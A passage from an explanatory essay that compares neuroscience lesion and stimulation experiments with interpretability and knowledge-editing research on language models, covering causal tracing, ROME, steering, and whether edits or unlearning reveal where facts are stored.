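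Experiments on a rabbit's blink come closest to finding what Lashley was looking for. A rabbit learns to blink at a tone that repeatedly precedes a puff of air to the eye. David McCormick and Richard Thompson (1984) found that a small lesion in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, abolished this learned blink but left the reflex blink to the puff of air intact. The learned blink therefore needed that region, but the lesion might have interrupted a pathway that carries the memory out to the muscles. So David Krupa, Judith Thompson and Richard Thompson (1993) used a drug to silence parts of the circuit temporarily during training, in *Localization of a Memory Trace in the Mammalian Brain*. When they silenced the red nucleus, a structure on the way from the cerebellum to the muscles, the rabbits did not blink at the tone until the drug wore off, but then did so immediately, so they had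 learned the response without being able to show it. When they silenced the region of the cerebellum, the rabbits showed no sign of having learned anything and afterwards had to learn the blink from the beginning.

The two experiments interfere at different times as well as at different sites, so together they can separate a place where learning happens from a place that only passes the result on, which neither could do convincingly alone. They leave open whether the silenced region holds the memory trace itself or supplies something that another region needs in order to learn. Thompson's group reduced that doubt with recordings and with separate tests of the structures on either side.

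Young, Hilgetag and Scannell also thought that lesions could give reliable answers when combined with other evidence. They built a small network that reproduced the Sprague effect, including the return of orienting after the second lesion, and used a formal method to work out from the lesions which structures contributed to orienting. The method gave the right answer, but to use it they had to know how the structures were connected, and they held that even this knowledge is not enough by itself. No neuroscientist yet has a complete diagram of the connections in a rat, cat or monkey brain.

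## The case that language models avoid the neuroscientist's difficulties

Anyone who downloads GPT-J can read each of its 6 billion weights and compute every activation it produces on any text. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain, so some researchers expect models to be much easier to understand. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists six reasons why studying the inside of neural networks is easier than neuroscience, though Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, admits to knowing little about neuroscience. Lindsay (2022), a neuroscientist, writes in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that researchers can observe and alter an artificial network far more thoroughly than the nervous system of even the simplest animals, such as the worm *C. elegans*. If they are right, some of the errors in brain research came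 from poor access to the brain, and researchers who edit models need not repeat them.

### Reading everything and repeating it exactly

Neuroscientists record from a small share of a brain's cells and have to guess which ones will matter. Otchy and colleagues had also recorded from HVC, a nucleus they had not damaged, and without those recordings they could not have explained why finches recovered their song after the lesion. Researchers studying a model don't have to guess which neurons to record, because they can record all of them. Olah notes that they often do this for millions of ordinary inputs, without noise, and can return later to exactly the same neurons.

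Researchers can also read the connections in a language model. A map of a brain's connections does not by itself show whether each one excites or inhibits, or how strongly, whereas a model's weights give the sign and size of each one. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell needed to know the connections before they could infer function from lesions, so access to the weights removes one of the main obstacles to their method. But *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article in the online journal Distill, compares the weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program, which are complete but hard to understand.

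Olah adds that image-recognition networks have surprisingly few distinct neurons, because many share the same weights. He puts the human primary visual cortex at about 150 million neurons and the early layers of the image network InceptionV1 at about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough to study one by one. This advantage is weaker for language models. A transformer also shares weights, since it applies the same matrices at every token, but it still has far too many neurons to examine them all by hand. The sharing also makes editing harder. The matrix that ROME changes acts on every word of every text, so an edit meant for "Tower" also affects other words to the extent that their keys overlap with the tower's.

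Language models also let researchers repeat a trial exactly. Newsome and colleagues could never put a monkey in the same state twice, so they compared averages over many trials with and without current. A model with fixed weights gives the same probabilities for the same prompt every time, apart from rounding differences between machines, so a researcher can run one prompt with and without a change and attribute the whole difference to that change.

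Testing a model also doesn't change it. Practice changed the visual cortex of Akitake and colleagues' mice, but a model's weights stay the same until someone alters them, and the researcher can keep an untouched copy. Different laboratories can therefore study the same network. Olah and his collaborators can all examine neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, which they identify as a car detector. Hase and colleagues could test causal tracing on GPT-J, the model that Meng and colleagues had edited. The groups that disagreed about area LIP had to use different monkeys and injections.

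Running the same causal trace twice will give the same map, but using a different kind of noise might give a different one. Hu and colleagues point to evidence that the results of activation patching depend on how the experimenter corrupts the input and which measure of success they use.

### Changing one part at a time

Histed, Bonin and Reid found that a weak current excites scattered cells, some of them millimetres from the electrode. A language model avoids this problem because setting one neuron to zero leaves every other neuron in its layer unchanged.

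The effects of the change spread because later layers read the altered residual stream. Strick made a similar objection to Graziano's long trains of stimulation. But while nobody can hold the rest of a monkey's brain fixed, an experimenter can block the spread in a model by holding later components at values saved from another run. Meng and colleagues did this when they froze the MLPs in their noisy state to test whether restoring hidden vectors still brought back the correct prediction.

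Olah gives examples of what this precision allows. Bau and colleagues (2018) removed trees and windows from computer-generated pictures by silencing particular neurons. Hilton and colleagues (2020) blinded an artificial agent to one kind of enemy while leaving its other abilities intact. Cammarata and colleagues (2021) rewrote a large part of a network from scratch and put their version into the model. Writing a replacement can test an explanation more severely than a lesion can, because someone who has misunderstood what a part does will probably write one that doesn't work.

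Researchers can also try the same intervention at every layer of a language model, as Meng and colleagues did with ROME, whereas Newsome and colleagues left open whether other areas along the motion pathway would give the same result as MT. Researchers also choose which parts of a model to remove instead of relying on the damage that strokes happen to cause, so the bias that Mah and colleagues traced to blood vessels doesn't arise.

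Finally, an experimenter can replace one of the model's internal states with another that the model itself produced, whereas microstimulation probably makes cells fire together that rarely do so in normal life. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Position*, a paper on causal claims about neural networks. The experimenter runs a model on "The Colosseum is in", saves its activations at layer 5, and puts them into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now answers "Rome", the change was caused by a state that the model reaches on ordinary text. The swap is still somewhat artificial, since a Colosseum state may never otherwise occur in the middle of a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Liu and colleagues came closest to such a swap in the brain when they reactivated the cells that had been active while a mouse learned to fear a box, but they couldn't reproduce the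 original pattern of firing.

### What full access leaves unsolved

Lindsay also draws a less optimistic lesson, that better recordings alone won't be enough to explain the brain. Neuroscientists who can't explain a result often appeal to an unrecorded region, a chemical signal, or a change in the animal's state. Researchers who have measured everything in an artificial network can't do this, so if they still can't explain how the network works, their methods of analysis are probably at fault.

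She therefore proposes testing those methods on artificial networks. Researchers would use a method to form a hypothesis about how a network works, then test it with a new experiment on the network. If the prediction fails, the method has produced a plausible but inaccurate explanation. She prefers artificial networks to a simulated microprocessor because they share basic properties with real neural networks, such as units that each combine weighted signals from many others. Another advantage, in her view, is that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, because testers who already knew the answer could be guided by it.

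Lindsay cites tests of this kind on artificial networks in which sharp tuning, a strong response to one kind of stimulus, mattered much less to performance than expected, and in which strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. These results count against neuroscientists' long-held assumption that a sharply tuned cell is an important one. They are also a warning for anyone who picks a site to edit by what its neurons respond to, though they apply less directly to Pan and colleagues, who chose neurons by the words those neurons push the model towards.

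The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, is more pessimistic. It cites results showing that the number of interventions needed to fully understand a network's circuits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because parts can act together and testing each one alone may miss what they do. GPT-J has 28 MLPs, one per layer. Removing them one at a time takes 28 experiments, and removing them in pairs takes 378. Removing every possible combination takes 2²⁸, or about 268 million, even with each MLP treated as a single part.

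The problem already affects causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues had to restore ten MLP outputs together to get a large effect. They tried only runs of ten consecutive layers, about forty of the roughly 6.5 billion ways to choose ten layers out of 48. This was a reasonable choice, but they could not have found a fact spread over ten layers far apart. The exponential figure is a worst case, and finding where one fact is stored is a smaller task than explaining a whole network. Even so, the claim that every layer can be tried is true only of layers taken one at a time or in a few convenient groups.

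Functions may even be easier to locate in the brain than in a language model. The LessWrong post *the case for radical optimism about interpretability* points out that widespread or long-running computations use more of the brain's energy, which favors keeping them concentrated. Brain regions are also fairly consistent in what they do. A transformer runs every layer on every token whatever the text, so it saves no energy by keeping a fact in one layer. A researcher could conceivably locate functions more easily with partial access to a system that concentrates them than with full access to one that spreads them out.

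### How an edit differs from an electrode

The comparison so far favours models, but weight edits have a weakness that electrodes mostly lack, because the editor searches for a change that produces a chosen result. ROME's editor searches for the vector v that makes "Rome" probable, and in GPT-2 XL it can adjust all of the vector's more than a thousand entries. Newsome and colleagues used the same 10 µA current at each site and predicted the direction of the effect from their recordings. Experimenters who map the motor cortex do raise the current until something moves, but they have only a few settings to adjust, and they don't search for a current that produces a movement chosen beforehand.

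A successful edit is therefore less surprising than a successful stimulation. The search makes success more likely wherever the fact is stored, which pushes the support ratio towards 1. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that random neurons worked almost as well as the chosen ones in the newer models. Evidence about where the fact is stored has to come mainly from effects that the search doesn't aim at, such as whether neighbouring facts survive. Inserting the saved Colosseum state would be a fairer counterpart to the MT experiment, because nobody has adjusted that state to produce "Rome". It is also cruder, because it brings in everything the model has computed about the Colosseum, not just its location.

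A weight edit also changes connections, so its closest counterpart in the brain is artificial synaptic change, as in Nabavi and colleagues' work on rats. Microstimulation is closer to steering, in which the experimenter adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs:

h → h + αs

Steering adds a vector s to a model's activation h, with α setting its strength, much as the size of the current does for an electrode. Joshi and colleagues describe steering vectors that reliably make a model more polite or more likely to refuse requests. Griffin and colleagues had to find out by experiment that their current replaced the motor cortex's own signals instead of adding to them. Someone experimenting on a model can choose either effect, adding a vector by steering or replacing one by activation patching.

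Steering and editing are more closely related than this suggests. A ROME edit adds c(v − Wk) to the layer's output for every word, where c is the overlap between that word's key and the tower's key. The edited layer therefore steers the model with the same vector every time it runs, at a strength that depends on how much the current word resembles "Eiffel Tower". This is like implanting an electrode that switches on when the tower comes up. In principle, such a device could work in a place that had never held the fact, as long as that place receives a signal that identifies the tower and can affect the answer.

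An ablated model can't relearn what it has lost while it answers, because its weights don't change, and this mostly helps the researcher. Lashley's rats relearned their lost habit, and Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys compensated for a silenced LIP within a few hundred trials. Ablation is therefore more like briefly silencing a brain area than destroying it, but it shares a problem with silencing. When Otchy and colleagues silenced the finches' nucleus Nif, they also disturbed HVC, and removing part of a model can likewise give later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. A model can also compensate without learning, through self-repair, and Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the extent of this varies from one input to another.

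Researchers who want to study relearning can retrain the ablated model. Lindsay notes that they can also intervene during the original training. They could therefore copy Kawai and colleagues' comparison by removing a component from one model before it learned a fact and from another afterwards. Training a large model several times would be expensive, though.

### What an intervention can establish

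Two papers from 2026 try to set out which conclusions these experiments allow. Joshi and colleagues use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. For the Eiffel Tower they would be roughly these:

- Association: does the state of a layer vary with the answer, so that an outside observer could read "Paris" from it?
- Intervention: if an experimenter changes the layer, how do the model's answers change, on average, over a set of prompts?
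- Counterfactual: would the model have answered this particular prompt differently if the layer had been in another state?

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues place causal tracing and ROME on the intervention rung, and they count "stores" and "encodes" among the words that make claims on the counterfactual rung above it. By their standard, a successful edit shows that changing these weights changes these answers, but it does not show that the layer stores the fact.

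Joshi and colleagues also estimated how often researchers make such a jump. They compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers about the internal workings of models with the method behind each claim. The wording was stronger than the method supported in 53.5% of the claims they could score, or 47.0% if they excused cases that might only be conventional phrasing. These figures are rough because the sample was not random, a language model did the main annotation, and a panel of seven models that included the first one repeated the classification with only moderate agreement. Joshi and colleagues say the result concerns the field's vocabulary and is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

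Joshi and colleagues' standard for counterfactual claims looks too strict in one respect. Pearl's method begins by inferring the hidden circumstances of a particular case, which is necessary with a patient because a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same person. A language model's run has no hidden circumstances, because the prompt and the weights determine everything up to the final probabilities. A researcher can therefore run the same prompt again with one activation changed and see what the model would have answered. Joshi and colleagues reply in effect that this technique, activation patching, lacks a model of how the underlying variables interact. Their objection is weaker for claims about the vectors themselves, but it is a good one for claims about concepts, such as "this layer holds the tower's location", because the model computes only with vectors and researchers have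 to justify translating them into concepts.

Their other concern is uniqueness, since several explanations may fit every experiment so far, and only a new kind of experiment can separate them. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. On this view, the main benefit of full access is that it allows more kinds of experiment, which can rule out more explanations. They think that editing knowledge needs a particularly precise answer. Identifying a group of related directions may be enough for steering, but editing a fact requires identifying the individual elements.

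Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can show that a component is relevant, meaning that changing it affects the behaviour, but not what operation the component performs, because the effect also depends on how the rest of the system responds. They recommend stating the proposed operation first, then deriving predictions that would fail if the component did something else. The predictions should cover where and when the effect appears, which later quantities change, and which stay the same.

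Meng and colleagues' proposal that middle MLPs look up facts about a subject can be tested by predicting what an edit will change. They tested such predictions on reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, but checked only the model's final answer. A more detailed test would check the intermediate steps, for example after an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. If the edited layer supplies the tower's location, later attention should carry the new location from "Tower" to the end of the prompt, and the information the model uses to answer questions about the tower's height should stay the same. If the edit merely makes the model more likely to produce the word "Rome", that effect might also appear in sentences about the tower's height.

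Hu and colleagues would also treat the idea that a layer is the right unit as a hypothesis. ROME assumes that the unit is a layer's weight matrix, and Pan and colleagues' method assumes that it is a small set of neurons. In monkeys' prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task information from the population after excluding the individually selective cells, so a search for single cells would have missed some of that information. The right unit may also differ between models. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms models use stay fairly consistent across training and model size, while the components that carry them out change. If the same is true of facts, knowing where GPT-J stores a fact about the Eiffel Tower would not show researchers where to find it in another model.

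## Whether facts can be edited only where they are found

If a successful edit shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layer where tracing finds that fact. Meng and colleagues found this match when they averaged over many facts. But the averages can match even when tracing is wrong about individual facts, and someone who wants to correct one error needs to know where that fact is. Hase and colleagues therefore traced and edited the same facts, one at a time.

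### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J already completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLPs, restoring five adjacent layers at a time, and recorded for each layer the largest share of the lost probability that restoration brought back at any token. Then they used ROME to replace the fact with a false one, separately at nine layers between the first and the last. They scored each edit by how far it moved the probability of the new answer o* towards 1:

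rewrite score = (p_after(o*) − p_before(o*)) / (1 − p_before(o*))

For example, an edit that raised the probability of "Sweden" as the location of a Spanish university from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.97/0.98, or 0.99.

ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 by default, and MEMIT, the same group's later method for editing many facts at once, also uses layers between 4 and 9. Many of the 652 facts had their strongest traces outside this range, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Even so, ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

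ROME generally worked no better on the facts that tracing placed at the edited layer. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a strong trace there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also measured how well they could predict an edit's score from what they knew about the edit, using R², the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for.

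| What the prediction uses | R² |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| The tracing effect at that layer | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

These figures probably make tracing look slightly worse than it is. ROME succeeded almost everywhere except at the last layer, so most of the variation must come from the gap between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to predict. The results for reworded prompts are a better test, because there the choice of layer alone explained only 27.9% of the variation. Tracing alone explained 0.1%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total by 2.4 percentage points, to 30.3%.

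Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing does poorly because the model spreads most facts thinly over many layers, so that an edit anywhere changes part of the fact. They repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added 0.2 points. The results were much the same with GPT-2 XL, with a different set of facts phrased as questions, and with ablation of MLP outputs in place of tracing.

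The best layer to edit depended on how success was measured. Edits in early and middle layers scored better on most measures, but edits in later layers did less damage to the model's general description of the subject. If a successful edit showed where a fact is stored, these measures would place the same fact in different layers.

### Five kinds of edit

Tracing might still locate facts well enough for purposes other than writing in a false answer, such as erasing a fact, which seems to depend more on finding it. Hase and colleagues tried five editing problems, which they illustrate with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". They tested each problem with ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. The last column gives the largest increase in R², across these methods, from adding the tracing effect to a prediction that already used the layer.

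| Editing problem | What the edit tries to do | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" probable | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Restore the answer the model gave when noise hid the university's name | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" improbable | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable than it already is | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" probable even though noise hides the university's name | 3.2 points |

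Fact Forcing is the one partial success. It matches causal tracing most closely because it uses the same noisy input and aims at the same answer, but it has little practical use, since nobody needs a model to locate a university when noise obscures its name. Tracing added 2.7 points with fine-tuning at one layer and 3.2 points with fine-tuning at five, far more than chance would produce. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noisy input, because changing only the target answer, or only whether the edit raised or lowered a probability, made little difference.

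The success was limited. With ROME, tracing added only 0.3 points to the prediction for Fact Forcing. For fine-tuned edits scored on reworded prompts instead of the original ones, it added 0.2 points, which is no more than chance. Even in the best case, always editing an early or middle layer would work better than using the trace to choose one.

### "Many layers could store a fact"

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing does not find the fact because every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer may be able to override what five or ten others contribute. An edit before those layers changes their input, and an edit after them can outweigh what they have already added. They summarise this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

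This hypothesis goes further than Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, because ROME also worked well outside the middle. Hase and colleagues did not test the hypothesis, and they give a reason to doubt it. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, since later layers depend on receiving the right inputs from earlier ones, so it ought to matter where a fact enters the residual stream. Alternatively, the edit may act through a dormant pathway, or the model may recall the same fact by more than one route.

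Their experiment also cannot show which of its two measurements is at fault. Tracing may be wrong about where GPT-J keeps a fact, or it may be right and editing may work whether or not it hits that place. Hase and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They think tracing still gives useful information about which internal states carry a fact, and that it correctly pointed to the last token of the subject, which is on average the best token to edit. They see tracing and editing as ways to answer different questions. If so, a successful edit adds no evidence for a traced location. Many earlier studies had used edits to check the locations they had found.

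They tested only short English prompts about simple relations, two models of at most 6 billion weights, and methods that work on whole MLP layers. They warn that larger models may behave differently, and the later experiments described here do not settle that question because none used a model with more than 9 billion weights.

### Truthfulness in sixteen attention heads

ROME searches for a vector that produces the desired answer, while other methods make cruder changes. A comparison between two locations may therefore depend on how good the edit is at each. To address this, Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked for the best possible edit at each location they compared.

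They started from inference-time intervention, an earlier method by Li and colleagues for making a model's answers more truthful. It acts on attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention component. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. The method has three steps.

1. Run the model on questions paired with true and false answers, and save every head's output, a vector of 128 numbers.
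2. For each head, train a probe, here a simple classifier that tries to tell from the head's output whether the answer was true. Keep the 16 heads whose probes are most accurate.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average output on false answers from the average on true ones. Add the resulting direction, suitably scaled, to the head's output whenever the model writes an answer.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Wang and Veitch scored the answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, since a model could avoid every false answer by declining every question.

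They first ran a control, applying the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the probed heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing the random heads often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would take this as good evidence that the 16 probed heads have a special role in truthfulness.

Then they replaced the recipe with an optimised edit. They trained it to raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones, using the following change to the residual stream r after an attention component:

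r′ = r + (a · o)Wb

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W is the fixed matrix that maps these outputs into the residual stream. Training adjusts only the vectors a and b. The product a · o is a single number, so the edit always adds a multiple of the same vector Wb, and the size of the multiple depends on the text. A ROME edit has the same form. To confine the edit to certain heads, they fixed the entries of b for all other heads at zero.

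For comparison, Wang and Veitch also trained this kind of change at every head in every layer, which gave a nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness. The optimised edit at the 16 probed heads did about as well as this full tuning, but it often did just as well at the random heads, including sets that had done almost nothing under the original recipe.

Editing 16 heads at once may give an editor enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so they drew 24 single heads at random and optimised an edit at each one. Five of the 24 matched full tuning, and none of those five had a probe with high accuracy. If the sample is typical, roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would do equally well alone, and those heads can hardly each be the sole location of truthfulness.

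The single-head restriction applies to b but not to a, which slightly weakens the result. The edit writes through one head but can set its strength by reading every head in the layer, so it is narrower than full tuning but broader than "one head" suggests. Location also mattered somewhat, since 19 of the 24 heads did not match full tuning.

### Why a weak edit can make a location look special

The random heads looked useless at first because the recipe computed poor edits for them. It uses the same activations to choose heads and to compute what to add to them. The probe is accurate, and the difference between the averages is a reliable direction, only where true and false answers produce clearly different outputs. Elsewhere the difference is mostly noise. The recipe therefore edits the selected heads better than the controls, so comparing them doesn't separate how much a head can affect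 the answers from how well the recipe can edit it.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how large this illusion can be. Suppose that every head could raise a model's truthfulness by the same 30 points if someone pushed its output in the ideal direction, and that a push at an angle φ from the ideal gives

gain = 30 × cos φ

Suppose a probed head and a random head can drive the effect equally well, but the recipe's direction is 37° off at the probed head and 84° off at the random one. The gains are then about 24 and 3 points, so the probed head appears eight times as effective.

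The monkeys that Murphey and Maunsell trained to detect current outside V1 improved with practice, much as the edits in Wang and Veitch's experiment improved with optimisation. In both cases, the apparent difference between sites shrank once there had been time to learn how to use each one.

A weaker edit may still be better evidence than a strong one. The recipe's direction comes from differences that arise when the model processes true and false answers, whereas an optimised edit may push a head into states that it would never otherwise reach. Someone who wants to know which heads the model uses for truthfulness might therefore prefer the cruder recipe. Wang and Veitch found that the probed heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. They speculate that these heads may matter more to what the model "knows" than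 to what it writes, but they don't regard this as rigorous evidence either. The experiment does, however, undermine the inference from "this edit works here and not there" to "the behaviour is located here".

The truthfulness result also concerns a behaviour rather than a fact. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA is a tendency across hundreds of unrelated questions, so one would expect that many parts of a model can influence it. The location of the Eiffel Tower is a single association with specific content. Pan and colleagues' control with random neurons is closer to editing a fact of that kind. It suggests that the truthfulness result extends to whether an edit succeeds, but less fully to how well the edit generalises.

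### Agreement on average

Some later evidence looks more favourable to the traced location. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that generate text differently from GPT-J. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks where its answer should go and fills them in over several steps, and it can use the text on both sides of each blank. Facts might therefore be located elsewhere in such a model. Park and Jo paired two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, with conventional models of similar size, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 respectively. Dream's developers had started from Qwen2.5's weights.

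In all four models, causal tracing pointed to the MLPs in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject, though the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one that removes MLP outputs, agreed with tracing. Park and Jo then edited 500 CounterFact facts with MEMIT, varying the token and the layers. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and, broadly, in the early and middle layers.

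This is agreement on average, and it is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found. Suppose tracing places 60 of 100 facts at layer 5 and the other 40 at layer 17, while edits work best at layer 5 for all 100. Both averages peak at layer 5, so tracing seems to have found the best layer to edit, but it is wrong for 40 of the facts. Detecting this requires tracing and editing the same facts and comparing the results for each one. Park and Jo could compare only the overall pattern across layers, because they traced facts from one dataset and edited facts from another.

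Tracing effects and editing success did not always follow the same overall pattern. Park and Jo ranked groups of layers by each and measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical order. The agreement was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream, in which edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had faded. In a smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT-m, tracing was strongest at the first token of the subject, while editing worked best at the last. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them all, which is sensible if tracing gives only a general region.

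Many of Park and Jo's edits failed because of how they had computed them. With one-token answers, edits succeeded 92% of the time in LLaDA and 98% in LLaMA-3. With four-token answers, the rate fell to 27% in LLaDA and 89% in LLaMA-3. Park and Jo had optimised the edit for an entirely blank answer, but LLaDA fills in a long answer a piece at a time, so it passes through partly filled states that the optimisation had not covered. When they included such states, LLaDA's success rate on four-token answers rose to 73%, even though they edited the same layers. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a fact is stored outside the edited layers, just as a successful one is weak evidence that the fact is stored in them.

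### Choosing components by what they do

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accept that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they attribute this to its selecting components that have a large effect on the final answer. Recall probably has at least two stages, in which MLPs first add facts about the subject to the residual stream and later components then extract the one needed for the answer. Guo and colleagues argue that measuring effects on the output favours the later components. Changing these may block the usual way of retrieving the fact but leave the fact in the model.

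So they looked for the lookup stage directly, in three models with between 7 and 9 billion weights. One of their datasets lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, assuming that those layers add the information. For CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few categories, they first identified the components that write the answer most directly, then the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

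They edited by fine-tuning only the chosen components. To keep the comparison fair, they selected the same number of weights whether they used the lookup method, a tracing method or random choice. They then put the edits through harder tests than repeating the original question.

- **Multiple choice.** After edits that changed the sports of a few athletes, they asked about the same athletes in a multiple-choice format. Only the lookup edits carried over to any useful degree, and they beat the other methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer.
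- **Relearning.** They retrained the edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. If the edit had merely hidden the facts, a little retraining might bring them all back. After edits guided by tracing, the model recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts. After lookup edits it recovered about 20%.
- **Probes.** In the early layers of models edited by tracing, a probe could still read the original sport almost perfectly. It found much less of it after lookup edits.

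Hase and colleagues measured whether an edited model gives the new answer, and the location of the edit hardly affects that. Guo and colleagues used a relearning test, similar to Lashley's experiments with rats, to measure how much of the old answer is left, and there location made a large difference.

The evidence for their method has some gaps. When they changed the sport of every athlete who played, say, basketball, all the methods performed about equally, though lookup did slightly better on the multiple-choice test. Relearning was a useful comparison in only one of the tasks, because in the others the model relearned either too easily or hardly at all, whichever components they had edited. The probe result is also not fully independent evidence, since they had used probes to choose the layers for the athletes.

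Even a robust edit doesn't prove that the edited components store the fact. If every route to an athlete's sport passes through certain early MLPs, changing those MLPs will affect every question format, whether they hold the fact or only supply something that other components need. Still, choosing components by their role leads to predictions that an edit can test, such as that the new answer should appear in the early layers as well as in the output. Hu and colleagues recommend this kind of test, which gives better evidence than a changed answer alone.

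### Facts planted in known weights

All of these studies rely on a guess about where the model stores a fact. Two others avoided this by inserting facts into chosen weights, so the correct location was known.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which aims to remove something a model has learned without damaging the rest. Many unlearning methods change only the weights that seem responsible for what is to be removed. Lee and colleagues compared three such methods with changing the same number of randomly chosen weights, and the random choice gave the best balance between forgetting and retaining in both models they tested. This could mean that location doesn't matter, or only that the three methods had found the wrong location. To find out which, they ran an experiment with questions and answers about invented authors.

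1. They trained a model on 90% of the questions, letting every weight change. This gave them a reference model that had never seen the rest.
2. They chose 10% of the MLP neurons' output columns at random and taught the model the remaining questions while allowing only those columns to change.
3. They made the model unlearn those questions, once by changing only the columns that had learned them and once by changing only a different random 10%.

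Lee and colleagues did this with four unlearning methods, two models of 7 and 8 billion weights, and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retaining. The right location did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the wrong one in seven, and none of the differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). They also trained each region to reproduce the reference model's MLP outputs layer by layer, not just its final answers. This worked about as well in the wrong region as in the right one. They conclude that there may be no single set of weights that an editor has to change.

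This is the clearest case against inferring storage from a successful edit. The experimenters knew which columns they had used to teach the model the facts, and unlearning worked equally well in a different region. After unlearning in the wrong region, the model's answers no longer revealed the facts, but the columns that had learned about the authors were unchanged, so whatever training had written into them was still there.

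That matters only if someone can get the facts back out, which Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested in *LACUNA*. They planted invented people's email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers in models of 1 and 7 billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. Because they fixed the locations before training, they could check directly whether an unlearning method changed the right weights.

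The leading unlearning methods performed well when judged by the model's answers, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks to recover the erased information often worked. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple one the true locations of the information, it erased the information thoroughly and withstood the attacks.

The two studies measured different things, so their results may not conflict. Lee and colleagues compared how well a model forgot some answers while keeping others, and Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the forgotten information could return. The best reading of both is that an editor can change a model's answers by editing any of many places in its weights, but can remove what the model learned only by editing the right place. That would also explain why Guo and colleagues found that a better location helped mainly in their harder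 tests. This is still an interpretation, because nobody has yet run the relearning and resurfacing tests on the models that Lee and colleagues trained.

Planted facts may also differ from ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to models in which training could change every weight, which is how language models normally learn. A planted fact has a definite location because the experimenters confined it to one tenth of the MLP columns or to scattered weights throughout the network. The experimenters also had to supply that location to get the good results in *LACUNA*, and none of the existing methods they tested came close to finding it.

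## Whether an edit can act through a route the model does not normally use

Lee and colleagues made models stop giving certain answers by changing weights that had never stored those answers. Such an edit may work through a dormant pathway, a route that could change the model's output but is not normally active. This would be the closest thing in a language model to evoking a behaviour by stimulating a brain site that does not normally produce it. ROME's arithmetic allows an edit to work this way, and experiments on GPT-2 suggest that this happens.

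### Editing an empty matrix

ROME's formula works even on a matrix that holds nothing, as a two-by-two example shows. Suppose that the tower's key is k = (1, 0), that the value leading to "Rome" is v = (0, 3), and that C is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The formula then reduces to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

Suppose W is the identity matrix too. Before the edit, the layer returns (1, 0) for the tower, so the correction v − Wk is (−1, 3). The edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (3, 1). It sends k to (0, 3), as intended, and still sends (0, 1), the key of another subject, to (0, 1).

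Suppose instead that W is all zeros, so the layer returns (0, 0) for every subject and stores nothing. The correction is (0, 3), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (3, 0). It also sends k to (0, 3) and still sends (0, 1) to (0, 0). Both edits succeed and leave the output for the other subject unchanged, although only one of the original matrices stored anything to overwrite.

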